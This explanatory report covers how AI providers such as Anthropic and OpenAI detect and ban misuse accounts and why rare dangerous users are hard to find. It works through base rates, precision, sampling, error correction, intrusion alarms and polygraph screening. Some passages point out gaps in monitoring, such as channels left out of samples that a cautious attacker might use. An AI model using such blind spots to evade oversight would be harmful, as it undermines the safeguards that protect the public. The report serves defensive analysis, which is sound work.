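# Detecting and banning misuse of AI services when dangerous users are rare

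## How AI providers police accounts, and why rarity is the difficulty

Account enforcement means finding users of an online service who break its rules and limiting or ending their access. Companies that run AI models do this for much the same reason that banks and email services do, which is that almost anyone can sign up, including people who intend harm. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, keep their models on their own computers and let people use the models through accounts. Software scans account activity, staff read some of what it flags, and the company can close accounts that break the rules.

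Such closures now number in the millions. Most are probably for minor violations, because the rules cover many of these and few people set out to commit a massacre or break into a power company. Providers most need to find those few people.

### A refusal and a ban

When a chatbot declines to help someone with a weapon, the provider has acted on one request. The refusal comes partly from the model's training and partly from classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories such as "likely malware request". According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude set up to detect one kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer.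 The user still has the account and can rephrase the request a minute later.

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate that user's access. A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal because the user also loses the harmless uses of the service, so the provider needs stronger evidence than one blocked answer before banning someone. Anthropic tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Some blocks fall on subjects where honest and dishonest requests look alike. For example, a tester hired by a company to break into its network needs much the same code as a criminal would. People who do such work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to Anthropic for access with adjusted safeguards.

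An account can also break the rules without sending any message that a model should refuse. A propaganda operation might ask for five hundred bland comments on local news, and nothing would look wrong until someone saw them together. To catch this, Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account.

### From scan to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines the usual steps fairly fully, focusing mainly on violence. The first is an automated scan. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, models that reason about a text before judging it, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Reports from users and outsiders supplement the scan, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The scan has to be cheap to run because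 it covers so much. Anthropic says its own classifiers handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and it has to limit both computing costs and the number of harmless users it bothers.

When the scan finds signs that a conversation or account may break the rules, it raises a flag. At OpenAI, trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and consider the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. For example, a frightened bystander and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence about a shooting. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, pass it up for closer examination, or find a violation.

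When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it disables the account, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Staff investigate a limited set of cases that point to serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, a practice that came under public scrutiny after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews its decision.

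Many accounts are handled in fewer steps. Anthropic blocks fraudulent sign-ups, some of which may never produce a conversation to review. An older Anthropic text, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes rules and thresholds that trigger some actions automatically, while staff audit the automated systems and decide borderline cases. A few accounts are investigated at much greater length. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators take leads from partners, public sources and its own detection tools. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. They then ban the accounts involved and use the findings to improve the classifiers.

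### What one ban total adds together

Anthropic can ban users for a wide range of conduct. Its current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The policy forbids automated account creation, spam, erotic chat, plagiarism and access from unsupported regions. It also forbids ransomware, attacks on water treatment plants and the design of biological weapons.

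A low-harm violation breaks the provider's rules but is likely to do little damage. Examples include spam, prohibited sexual text and use from an unsupported country. A dangerous account belongs to someone trying to cause severe harm, for example through a mass attack, a biological weapon or a major computer intrusion. Much misuse falls between the two, especially fraud and harassment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases at the severe end that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an espionage group that Anthropic identifies as Russian targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European. Anthropic cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

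Anthropic publishes a single ban total for each half-year. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for January to June 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026), and 11.4 million for January to June 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). The last total is nearly eight times the one before it, and Anthropic published it without an explanation.

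Nobody can tell from these totals whether dangerous use rose eightfold, fell or stayed the same. Anthropic does not break them down by type of violation. For the two latest figures, it lists violations of its Usage Policy, its consumer and commercial terms of service, and its supported regions policy as grounds for enforcement. A person who only signed up from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as one who wrote ransomware. For the two earlier figures, the company named only the Usage Policy. Perhaps only the wording changed, but if the company also changed what it counted, the earlier and later figures are not comparable. More violators, better detection or one large wave of fake registrations could each have raised the total.

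Anthropic could break down its ban total more finely, since it already divides its child-safety reports by how it found the material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of those reports came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The figures in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) cannot replace the missing breakdown of bans, because they cover only the Claude.ai features that fall within that law, which regulates online platforms in the European Union.

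Ban totals are also hard to interpret because one person or business can control many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes businesses that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, partly to customers in China, where Anthropic does not offer the service. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic bans an account in such a network, a new one replaces it. A single business can therefore add tens of thousands of accounts to a ban total and keep operating.

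Revenue is another measure of how common rule-breaking is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is a large share, so enforcement costs the provider income. Like the ban total, this figure does not separate grave misuse from trivial misuse.

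The latest total works out to about 63,000 bans a day, so software very probably decides most of them. If a person spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the week, for the bans alone.

Counts of serious misuse, where they exist, are much smaller than counts of all banned accounts. Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper covered only accounts with enough detail to study, so the true number of such bans is higher by an unknown amount. It also rated many of the 832 as low risk.

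### Four counts that describe a detector

A fictional service with 100 million active accounts a month will illustrate the difficulty throughout. One million of these accounts commit low-harm violations, 100 are dangerous, and none are in both groups. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

The base rate of a kind of account is its share of all accounts. Here it is 1 in 100 for low-harm violators and 1 in a million for dangerous accounts.

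Suppose the service builds a detector for dangerous accounts. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous accounts, and by mistake it also flags one in every thousand of the others. Each account then falls into one of four cells (the mistaken flags are rounded to the nearest hundred):

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 100,000 | 100,090 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 99,899,900 | 99,899,910 |
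| **Total** | 100 | 99,999,900 | 100,000,000 |

Three measures come out of the table:

- Recall is the share of truly dangerous accounts that the detector flags: 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of accounts that are not dangerous but that the detector flags as dangerous: 100,000 ÷ 99,999,900, or about 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that truly are dangerous: 90 ÷ 100,090, or about 0.09%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

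If about one account in a million is dangerous, then even with a detector that has 90% recall and a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a reviewer who opened flagged accounts at random would read about 1,100 for each dangerous one.

Recall uses only the column of dangerous accounts, and the false positive rate uses only the column of the rest, so neither has to change when dangerous accounts become rarer. Precision uses the top row, which combines a small fraction of an enormous group with a large fraction of a tiny one. An equally good detector for low-harm violators correctly flags 900,000 of the one million and wrongly flags 99,000 of the other 99 million accounts. Its precision is about 90%, whereas flags from the detector for dangerous accounts are almost always wrong, even though the two have the same recall and false positive rate.

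Accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector sorts correctly, is a misleading measure when dangerous users are this rare. The detector in the table sorts 99.9% of accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99.9999%.

The provider also cannot see the whole table. It can investigate the flagged accounts in the top row and learn, with effort, which are dangerous. But the ten dangerous accounts that the detector missed are among almost 100 million others, with nothing to distinguish them. A provider therefore learns a good deal about its detector's precision from everyday enforcement, but very little about its recall.

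Suppose the fictional service bans all of its million low-harm violators but finds none of the 100 dangerous accounts. Its ban total is 1,000,000. If it had also caught all the dangerous accounts, the total would be 1,000,100. Anthropic reports its latest total to the nearest hundred thousand, and with that rounding the published number would be the same in both cases.

The provider also can't just go after the busiest offenders. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the kind and number of attack techniques they ask about. The group behind one espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users had comparable profiles. The provider can't ignore minor offences either, even though they make up almost everything it catches, because spam and fake accounts do real damage in bulk and a banned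 user can return through a fake account.

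## Estimating how common each kind of violation is

The fictional service's 100 dangerous accounts are an assumption of the example. A real provider has to estimate the number of dangerous accounts separately for each kind of violation.

### Why ban and flag counts are poor estimates

A provider cannot infer base rates directly from its counts of bans and flags, because both counts depend on how hard it looks for violations. If it hires more investigators, or lowers the score at which its software raises a flag, the counts rise even if users behave as before.

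The counts also depend on the rules and on how strictly the provider applies them. Social Media Today, a trade publication, noted less enforcement in several areas after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its approach to moderation. A change like that lowers the count even if users behave as before. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how Anthropic studies the use of its models, reported that the company generally did not remove an account for a single violation of its rule against sexually explicit content, so the ban total would leave out most people who broke that rule only once.

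Repeat registration, already a problem with Anthropic's ban totals, can greatly inflate the counts. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users who were fake rose from about 4% to about 5%. Programs that register accounts in bulk add to the removal count every time Facebook removes one of their accounts, but they add to the share of fake users only while the accounts survive. A 2019 news report, *Facebook pulls down over 3 billion fake accounts*, describes an earlier period in which removals nearly doubled, which the company attributed to automated bulk registration.

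Other internal figures have similar gaps. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company pointed out that this percentage leaves out the hate speech it missed. User complaints are not a reliable substitute. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the actual frequency of violations on Pinterest, an image-sharing service.

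### Random samples and the rule of three

A random sample avoids most of these problems. The provider draws accounts at random from all active ones, flagged or not, and reviewers label each. The share of violators in the sample estimates their share of all active accounts.

This works well for low-harm violations. In a sample of 10,000 accounts from the fictional service, reviewers would find about 100 low-harm violators, and the 95% range for the base rate would be roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. But the same sample would have only a 1% chance of containing any dangerous accounts.

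When a random sample of n accounts contains no cases, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Finding no cases in a sample of 10,000 accounts therefore puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000, which means this service could still have up to about 30,000 dangerous accounts.

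To bring the limit down to one in a million, reviewers would have to examine about 3 million accounts and find no dangerous ones. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. This would still give only an upper limit, because the service has to find some cases to measure the rate. A sample of 10 million accounts would contain about ten dangerous ones, and a count of ten would be consistent with any total from about 50 to 180 across the service. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes estimating an upper bound along with the rate, set so that the true rate lies at or below it with a probability of at least 97.5%.

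The rule of three assumes that a reviewer who opens a dangerous account will recognise it. If reviewers recognise only half the dangerous accounts they open, the limit doubles to 6/n. Missed accounts are a serious problem when the violation depends on what the user intends, because a careful attacker's conversations may look like a student's.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a more cautious assumption when searching for new kinds of misbehaviour by the company's models. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given about 1 in 230,000 for the same sample,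 because it treats a single occurrence as enough.

### Sampling suspicious accounts more heavily

A provider can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily from accounts that its software flags as suspicious, then correcting for the imbalance. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling for this. A classifier divides the material into groups by score, people label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group's violation rate by the group's share of all the material. Because people assign the labels, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

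Suppose the fictional service divides its accounts with the detector described earlier, which flags 90 of the 100 dangerous accounts and one in a thousand of the others. It then reviews 20,000 accounts from each group:

| | Accounts | Dangerous | Expected finds in 20,000 | Accounts each find represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 100,090 | 90 | 18 | 5 |
| **Not flagged** | 99,899,910 | 10 | 0.002 | 4,995 |

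The method works very well among the flagged accounts. Reviewers find about 18 dangerous accounts, each representing five, so they estimate the total at 90. A simple random sample of 40,000 accounts would almost certainly have contained none.

The sample of unflagged accounts is nearly useless. In 499 trials out of 500, the reviewers find nothing and estimate zero, and in the remaining one they find a single dangerous account and estimate about 5,000. These estimates average out to the correct answer of ten, so the method is unbiased, but no single trial comes close. By the rule of three, if reviewers find nothing in a sample of 20,000 unflagged accounts, the detector could still have missed up to 15,000 dangerous ones. Lowering that limit to 100 would again take about 3 million reviews.

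Pinterest uses a finer version of the method every day. Its system gives each image or video its own chance of selection, based on its views and risk score, instead of forming groups. The chance rises with both, and every item has at least a small one. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues found that adding the risk score to the selection rule raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas, for the same number of labels.

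They also simulated deteriorating scores. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its margin of error grew by up to 63%. The margin grew more when sampling relied too heavily on the scores. With the setting that relied on them most, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with a moderate setting, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected carried very large weights. About 0.5% of the simulated items were violations, which is 5,000 times the rate of dangerous accounts in the fictional service.

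Machine labelling has made very large samples affordable. Pinterest's language models label more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. At that speed, labelling 3 million accounts would take three days, though an account's full history takes longer to read than a picture. But the labelling model also makes mistakes, and these can outnumber the real cases, as a detector's false flags do.

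### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If a provider knows how often its labelling software errs, it can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flag rate, meaning the share of all accounts that the software flags, has two parts:

flag rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

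true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For low-harm violations in the fictional service, the flag rate is 0.999%, the false positive rate is 0.1% and the recall is 90%. The formula gives 0.899% ÷ 89.9% = 1%, the correct base rate.

For dangerous accounts, the flag rate is 0.10009%, and almost all the flags are false positives. With the exact false positive rate, the formula still returns 100 dangerous accounts. But if the provider believes the false positive rate is 0.099% when it is really 0.1%, this error of 0.001 percentage points raises the estimate by about 11 times the true number of dangerous accounts, to about 1,200. If the error goes the other way, the formula returns about minus 1,000. The same error hardly matters for low-harm violators, because it would shift the estimate by only about 1,100 out of a million violators.

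The estimate would remain unreliable even if the service measured the false positive rate more precisely. To know a rate of 0.1% to within 0.001 percentage points, the service would have to check about 38 million harmless accounts, and the count of dangerous accounts could still be wrong by more than a thousand. Errors in recall matter much less, because if true recall were 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would be only about a ninth too low.

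Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For dangerous accounts in the fictional service, the false positive rate is 99.9% of the measured rate. They also measure the software's errors on items drawn by the same sampling method, since an easier test set could overstate its accuracy on real traffic.

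Human labels contain errors as well. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers agreed noticeably better with expert judgements than a single reviewer did. When Meta measures how often its removals are correct, it may have two people review a sample, with a third deciding if they disagree.

### What AI providers have published

The closest AI providers have come to publishing a base rate for users is in mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These users were not breaking rules, but estimating how common they are poses the same measurement problem.

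Rates are lower when providers count messages instead of users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate for users, because someone in a crisis also asks about other things. A base rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider states whether it counted messages, conversations or accounts.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these figures considerably, and it gave no false positive rate. If the 0.07% were a raw flag rate from software with 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, the true figure would be about 0.02%. These estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, but their exact digits are not very reliable. Even so, the smallest of the three user rates is 700 times the base rate of dangerous accounts in the fictional service.

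OpenAI has also published rates for its models' own conduct. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a deployment simulation. The company samples real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model labels the replacements. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It expected prohibited sexual content in about 0.07% of turns, up from 0.05% with the previous model.

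These rates measure how often the model gives bad answers, so they are a poor guide to how many users have bad intentions. If the model refuses every request from a would-be bomber, that person adds nothing to the rate, while a harmless user whose joke draws an abusive reply raises it. Training the model to refuse more would lower the rate even if the number of malicious users doubled.

The forecasts are fairly accurate for common behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, across tests that drew on about 1.3 million conversations. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

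Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, traffic from developers' own software and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A cautious attacker has reason to choose several of these, so the samples may miss dangerous users, and larger samples with the same exclusions would not fix that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports content safety error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI cautions that these rates do not represent average traffic. The card also compares how often two models misbehaved in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, but this comparison provides no information about outside users.

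Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and has a model write a title and description for each group. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Analysts compared the groups with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers and found false alarms on job applications and on combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They also found gaps, such as a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes in which the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations.

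Clio was good at finding abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic banned. Reviewers checking a random sample of conversations one at a time would have counted these as harmless.

Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio was not useful for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and could not prove that a behaviour was absent. In ordinary research use, Clio also discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives groups of fewer than 50 chats as an example. Anthropic drops that protection for safety investigations, but a hundred attackers working on unrelated projects would still not form a group. Anthropic's newer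 account-wide analysis of summaries builds on a similar idea.

OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that evaluators outside the company generally cannot see private conversations. It tested the public WildChat collection as a substitute, and the resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. WildChat is therefore useful for estimating common model failures, but it is a poor place to look for attackers because its contributors agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

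### What social media companies measure

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta estimates the share of all content views that go to violating material because, as Facebook (2019) explained, a post does harm by being seen and some posts reach far more people than others. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content for 0.20% to 0.21%. YouTube's violative view rate is also a share of views estimated from a sample, but it can't be compared directly with Meta's figures because YouTube publishes one combined rate for its rules and Meta publishes separate rates for different policies.

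A measured rate can change even when the true rate does not. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate for nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), better training had also raised the measured rate of graphic content on Facebook. A provider that wants to track a trend should therefore have its new reviewers, or its new labelling model, relabel some of the old samples.

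AI providers can use the same sampling method as social media platforms, but they should not measure prevalence per view. A sample of views catches the most widely seen material because viral posts appear in it often. Usually only one person sees a chatbot conversation. If that person is designing a pathogen, the conversation may be the most harmful on the service and still count as one item among billions. For enforcement, the provider needs a rate per account, and ideally per person.

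### Which base rates a provider can know

A provider can measure how common a violation is if it affects at least about 1 in 1,000 accounts and reviewers can recognise it from the account. Samples of tens of thousands of accounts are enough, and the provider can repeat them every month. For rates between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the provider needs to label hundreds of thousands or millions of accounts by machine and have people check everything the machine flags. The resulting estimate should be accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 100,000.

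Some violations are hard to measure even when they are common. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying and harassment. Coordinated campaigns and use from unsupported countries are also hard for AI providers to measure, because the evidence is in the connections between accounts or the user's location, and rarely in the text.

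A provider can set lower and upper limits on the number of dangerous accounts. The lower limit is the number of confirmed cases. If the fictional service investigates all 100,090 flagged accounts and confirms 90 as dangerous, it has at least 90. To set an upper limit, it can review a random sample of the unflagged accounts. If reviewers find no dangerous accounts in a sample of 3 million, the total is at most about 190, but if they find none in a sample of 20,000, it could be as high as about 15,000. Both upper limits assume that reviewers recognise a dangerous account when they see one.

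Within such a range the provider has to rely on threat modelling, which means estimating who might attempt a given harm, what help they would need and whether they would seek it from this service. Analysts can draw on outside evidence such as past attacks, police cases and leads from other companies. If they believe that 500 groups worldwide are attempting major intrusions and that a fifth of them use the service, they would estimate 100 groups. Either input could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so the provider should test its plans against several possible numbers of dangerous accounts, perhaps 20, 100 and 1,000, and prefer a plan that works tolerably for all of them.

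## Working out what a flag means

Once a provider has a range for the number of dangerous accounts, it can work out how likely a flagged account is to be one of them. At the fictional service, whose detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, 90 of the 100,090 flagged accounts are dangerous, so precision is 0.09%. Precision would be 0.02% if the service really had 20 dangerous accounts and 0.9% if it had 1,000.

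Bayes' theorem gives the same answer from rates instead of counts:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both dangerous and flagged, here 0.00009%. The denominator is the flag rate from the Rogan–Gladen correction, here 0.10009%.

Another version of the theorem uses odds, the number of dangerous accounts for each harmless one:

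odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Before the scan, the odds that an account is dangerous are 1 to 999,999. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 1,111. A flagged account is still almost certainly harmless, so a flag is a good reason to review the account but a very poor reason to ban it.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

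Recall cannot rise above 100%, so improving it can do little for precision. If the fictional service's detector caught all 100 dangerous accounts instead of 90, precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%. The false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten several times over, and each time precision improves greatly:

| False positive rate | False flags | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
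|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 47% | 33% |

When dangerous accounts are this rare, almost every account is one that could be flagged by mistake. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be as low as recall times the base rate, which here is 0.9 in a million. For the far more common low-harm violations, cutting the false positive rate tenfold would only raise precision from 90% to 99%.

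The base rate affects precision as much as the false positive rate does, but a provider can change the base rate only by choosing which accounts to scan. Recall still determines how many attackers the service misses.

### Intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI providers did. Intrusion detection systems search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how accurate these systems would have to be.

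In a medical example, a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. People who commit the base-rate fallacy overlook how rare the disease is and guess a much higher number.

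Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The network produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in about ten records, so about 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. When Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, that higher rate produced 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones.

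Axelsson concluded that the intrusion detector needed a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000. One officer could perhaps check 100 alarms a day, but he believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them. He based this belief on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run similar experiments on intrusion alarms.

Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found several systems whose false positive rates were ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was only because the harmless traffic had not changed between training and testing. An AI provider's harmless traffic changes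 whenever a new feature attracts new users, so the provider has to keep measuring its false positive rate.

Dangerous accounts at the fictional service are 20 times rarer than intrusion records on Axelsson's network. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of 1 in 2 million for two-thirds of its flags to be correct. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposes waiting for further signals before acting on a user, because single alarms are unreliable.

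### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, has used polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen its employees for spying. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee calculated what such screening would achieve in an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It compared two thresholds for failing the same test:

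| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. The second would leave 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee called the choice between the two "unacceptable" and advised against relying on the polygraph to screen employees.

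The calculation assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence suggests, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, and its committee expected real screening to be less accurate than laboratory tests. Spies are also 1,000 times as common in the imaginary workforce as dangerous accounts are at the fictional service. At the service, the stricter threshold would flag 20 dangerous accounts and about 390,000 others.

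The committee accepted that an inaccurate screening test can be useful if a better test can check the positive results, as often happens in medicine. The polygraph had no follow-up test of this kind. The committee said that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, not as grounds for acting against an employee. An AI provider is in a better position because its reviewers can read what a flagged user wrote, although the text does not always reveal the user's intent.

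The department later cut the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Screening fewer people can raise the base rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 imaginary employees hold the most sensitive jobs, and 8 of the 10 spies are among them. The more sensitive threshold would then flag about 6 spies and 159 loyal employees, a precision of almost 4% instead of 0.5%. However, nobody would test the other two spies.

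### ROC and precision-recall curves

The two polygraph thresholds are two points on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An evaluator draws the curve by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The polygraph's accuracy index is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a spy, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

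A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds. Random guessing produces a flat line at the base rate, so for the fictional service the line would be at one in a million.

An ROC curve can make a detector of rare events look better than it is, because neither of its axes depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, showed this with simulated scores for 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. One of their detectors had an ROC area of 0.8 in both settings. At 50% recall, it correctly flagged 500 cases in each, but false flags rose from 160 in the balanced data to 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The precision-recall curve showed this fall, while the ROC curve stayed the same. At the fictional service, the same detector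 at 50% recall would flag 50 dangerous accounts and 16 million others.

A detector that does better on the ROC curve can also do worse on the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for one type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve, at 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054.

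For the fictional service, the useful part of the ROC curve would be too small to see. On a plot one metre wide, false positive rates below 1 in 100,000 would fit into the first hundredth of a millimetre. The area under the curve doesn't help much either. Suppose that the scores of harmless and dangerous accounts follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an ROC area of 0.99 would produce about 2.2 million false flags at 90% recall. The detector in the running example, with 100,000 false flags, would have an area of 0.999, and one whose flags were right half the time would have an area of 0.99999. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) describes a similar problem with software that predicts new links in networks with millions of members, where precision can be tiny despite an ROC area of 0.99.

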